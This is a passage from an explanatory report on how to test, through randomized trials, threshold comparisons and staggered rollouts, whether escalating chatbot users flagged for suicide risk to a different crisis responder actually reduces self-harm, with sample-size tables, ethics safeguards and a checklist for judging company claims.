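The most direct test is a randomized comparison. When the detector fires, the software randomly assigns the user to one of two acceptable responders, such as the default model and a stronger model, both using the same crisis protocol. Because the same detector flags both groups and assignment is random, any difference in outcomes beyond chance comes from the responder.

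The company should randomly assign each person, rather than each message, to one responder for the whole trial. Otherwise, the same person might get both responders, and nobody could tell which one had affected what happened later. The analysis must also include everyone in their assigned group, even those who left before the responder answered. Dropping these users would favour a responder that drives the most distressed people away.

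A trial with four groups could separate the effects of the model and its instructions. Each group would get one of two models, with either a permanent safety protocol or one that the software adds only after a flag. For this comparison, the company would have to assign users before the detector fires. The trial would show whether detection adds anything to a permanent protocol, which Areias and colleagues did not test.

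#### Just above and just below the threshold

If a company won't randomise, it can compare users who scored just above the threshold with those who scored just below it. A user who scores 0.501 is probably in about as much danger as one who scores 0.499, but only the first is escalated when the threshold is 0.5. A sudden drop in self-harm at that score would be evidence that escalation helps. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

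If a second check must confirm each flag, only some of the users above the threshold are escalated. Suppose that 1 per cent of users just below the threshold harm themselves, compared with 0.9 per cent of those just above it, and that the second check confirms only 40 per cent of the flags. The whole difference of 0.1 percentage points then comes from the 40 per cent who were escalated, so the effect on them is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25 percentage points.

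The company should use the score from the first time a user comes near the threshold, because the responder may have influenced any later score. Nothing else, such as the banner or the wording of the reply, may change at the threshold. The result applies only to borderline cases, so it can't show whether escalation helps someone who has described a plan. It is most useful for deciding whether to move the threshold.

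#### Staggered rollout

Some responders cannot be introduced one user at a time. For example, a company that hires crisis counsellors may have to start in one region and add others as it recruits. If it randomizes the order of the regions, it can run a stepped-wedge trial like SCREEN.

This design can detect effects that spread between users. If people stop mentioning suicide because they learn that the chatbot may contact a counsellor, they will not be flagged, but a comparison of self-harm among all users in each region will still include them. That comparison needs far more people than one of flagged users, because the rate of self-harm among all users is so low.

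Anything else that changes during the rollout, such as the default model, can distort the result, as with the pandemic in SCREEN. A handful of regions is also a small sample, even if each has a million users. Assigning individuals is usually better when the software can do it.

### What the comparison group receives

Everyone in these trials, including the comparison group, should get a careful reply and a crisis referral. Unlike the patients in the hospital trials, a chatbot user may be alone at home, and the company has a specific reason to think the user is in danger. State laws also require the referral. If a user describes an immediate danger, the company should follow its emergency procedure, whichever group the user is in.

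Randomising between two responses is defensible when informed people don't know which is better. Giving one group Qwen without Sword Health's protocol would be a bad choice, because psychologists judged so few of its replies adequate. Qwen and GPT-5-chat scored almost the same when both used the protocol, so comparing them that way would be much easier to justify.

Adam's Law also appears to permit a trial in which an operator offers every child in imminent danger a direct connection to a crisis line and randomly decides whether to notify a linked parent as well. Nobody knows how much the notice adds. But many parents would be appalled to learn that chance had decided whether they were told, so the trial may be unacceptable even if it is lawful.

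Users should be able to agree in advance to take part, for example when they set up an account, because someone in crisis cannot properly weigh up a consent form. An ethics committee independent of the company should decide whether any part of the trial can go ahead without individual consent. A separate board should see the results as they arrive and be able to stop the trial. Such a board is important even when the extra help seems harmless, because in one trial an online skills course was followed by more self-harm.

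Replacing the responder for all users at once exposes them to an uncertain change, as an experiment does, but the company learns much less from it. Some people will still object to experiments on users in distress, and their objection is strongest when the company chooses the groups, checks the results and decides what to publish without outside supervision.

### How many users a trial needs

Trials commonly aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They also commonly use a 5 per cent significance level, which means a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none. For two equal groups with outcome rates p₁ and p₂, the number of users in each group is approximately

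n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To detect a fall from 2 to 1.6 per cent, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.015744) ÷ 0.000016 ≈ 17,300.

| Rate with the usual responder | Rate with the new responder | Users in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 73,000 |
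| 0.24% | 0.19% | 145,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 3.5 million |

Detecting half the effect requires a trial more than four times as large (second row). The effect can easily shrink by half if the new responder reaches only half of the people assigned to it.

The third row shows how false flags lower the self-harm rate among flagged users. If 12 per cent of flags are real, as in the earlier example of a detector with 99 per cent specificity, and 2 per cent of the real cases harm themselves, the rate among all flagged users is only 0.24 per cent. If users were randomised after a second check, and 58 per cent of confirmed flags were real, the trial would need about 30,000 users in each group instead of 145,000. However, it would not measure how the new responder affects people whom the second check cleared.

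The last row could represent deaths. In every row with a 20 per cent reduction, the comparison group has about 350 events, so the number of events matters more than the number of users. A company that announces "no deaths among 50,000 escalated users" has shown very little if it would have expected only five deaths.

A service with 100 million weekly users would flag about 1.1 million people a week using the detector in the example. If every flag came from a different person, it could enrol the 290,000 users needed for the third row in under two days and the 7 million needed for the last row in about six weeks. A start-up with 100,000 weekly users would need about five years for the third row alone. The largest companies would therefore find it harder to learn what happened to people after they closed the chat than to enrol enough of them.

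### Outcomes that come sooner

Because deaths are rare, most trials would also have to use intermediate outcomes, which are events that may make the harm more or less likely.

Contact with a crisis line is the easiest outcome to interpret. In a randomised trial, both groups face the same average risk at the start, so a difference in calls comes from the responder. The company should count calls that connect, because people may tap a button and hang up. It could give each group a different referral code so that the crisis line could report each group's total without revealing who called. The company would still need some evidence that calls help.

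Users' later distress is closer to the outcome that matters. The company could ask both groups a few standard questions the next day and again after a month, but many people won't answer, as happened in the trial on Koko. It could avoid this problem by running its detector on users' later conversations, but then a responder that taught people to hide their distress would look like a success.

Return visits are the hardest outcome to interpret. Someone who comes back may trust the chatbot or depend on it too much, while someone who doesn't may have recovered, taken offence or died. A large difference between the groups is a reason to investigate, but neither more nor fewer return visits should count as a benefit.

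### Linking chats to health records

A company needs information from outside its own service to count self-harm and deaths. An independent organisation could match the trial's participants to hospital and death records and return only the totals for each group. This would keep individual medical records from the company and chats from the hospitals.

Even the list of participants is sensitive, because it identifies people whom a detector flagged as possibly suicidal. One protection is to ask a broad group of users for permission and send the matching organisation the details of everyone who agrees, flagged or not, so that being on the list reveals nothing about risk. The organisation could receive the trial assignments separately, under a code.

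Many users will refuse, and others will have registered under a false name. If one flagged user in 20 can be matched, the company would have to flag 5.8 million users to enrol 290,000. If it randomises only among people who have agreed, the comparison between the two trial groups remains fair, but the result may not apply to everyone else, because those who agree may differ from those who don't.

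Even with perfect matching, hospital records leave out people who hurt themselves and never see a doctor. If a responder persuades more of these people to get treatment, recorded self-harm could rise while actual self-harm falls. Death records mostly avoid this problem, which is one reason to collect them even in a trial too small to detect a difference in deaths.

Adam's Law will require operators to keep certain records of a child's conversations about self-harm for at least three years if they have sent a notice about imminent danger, or if they know that the child died or was seriously hurt because of those conversations. These records should help investigators reconstruct individual failures, but investigators can't calculate a miss rate from them, because an operator may never learn about the children its detector missed.

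Testing may be easiest to start in a health system that offers a chatbot to its own patients, because it already has their names and records, as well as an ethics committee. The trial of care management and the online skills course was able to count self-harm for much the same reason. The health system's patients would differ from ChatGPT's users, but a trial there could measure harm directly instead of inferring it from replies.

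### A checklist for a company's claim

| Question | Convincing answer | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company count? | Self-harm, deaths, or distress measured later | Safe replies, referrals or banners alone |
| Who were the users? | Real people, including those flagged by mistake | Simulated users, or only confirmed emergencies |
| What was the comparison? | The current default model with the usual crisis resources | An old model, or no comparison |
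| How did users get into each group? | By chance, after the detector fired | Staff or users chose |
| Whom did the analysis include? | Everyone assigned, including people who left | Only people who accepted help |
| How many events were there? | Enough to detect a plausible benefit, with the interval given | A large number of users but no number of events |
| How many people did the company follow up? | Most of both groups, for weeks or months | Few replies, or more from one group |
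| What happened to people the detector missed? | A separate audit that includes unflagged conversations | The company reviewed only flags |
| Did the company look for harm? | Figures on needless escalation, concealment and people who stopped using the service | "No complaints" |
| Is the tested system still in use? | Same detector, threshold and responder, or a new test since the change | A model or threshold has changed since |
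| Who checked the result? | Outside researchers with access to the data and a plan published in advance | A summary from the company alone |
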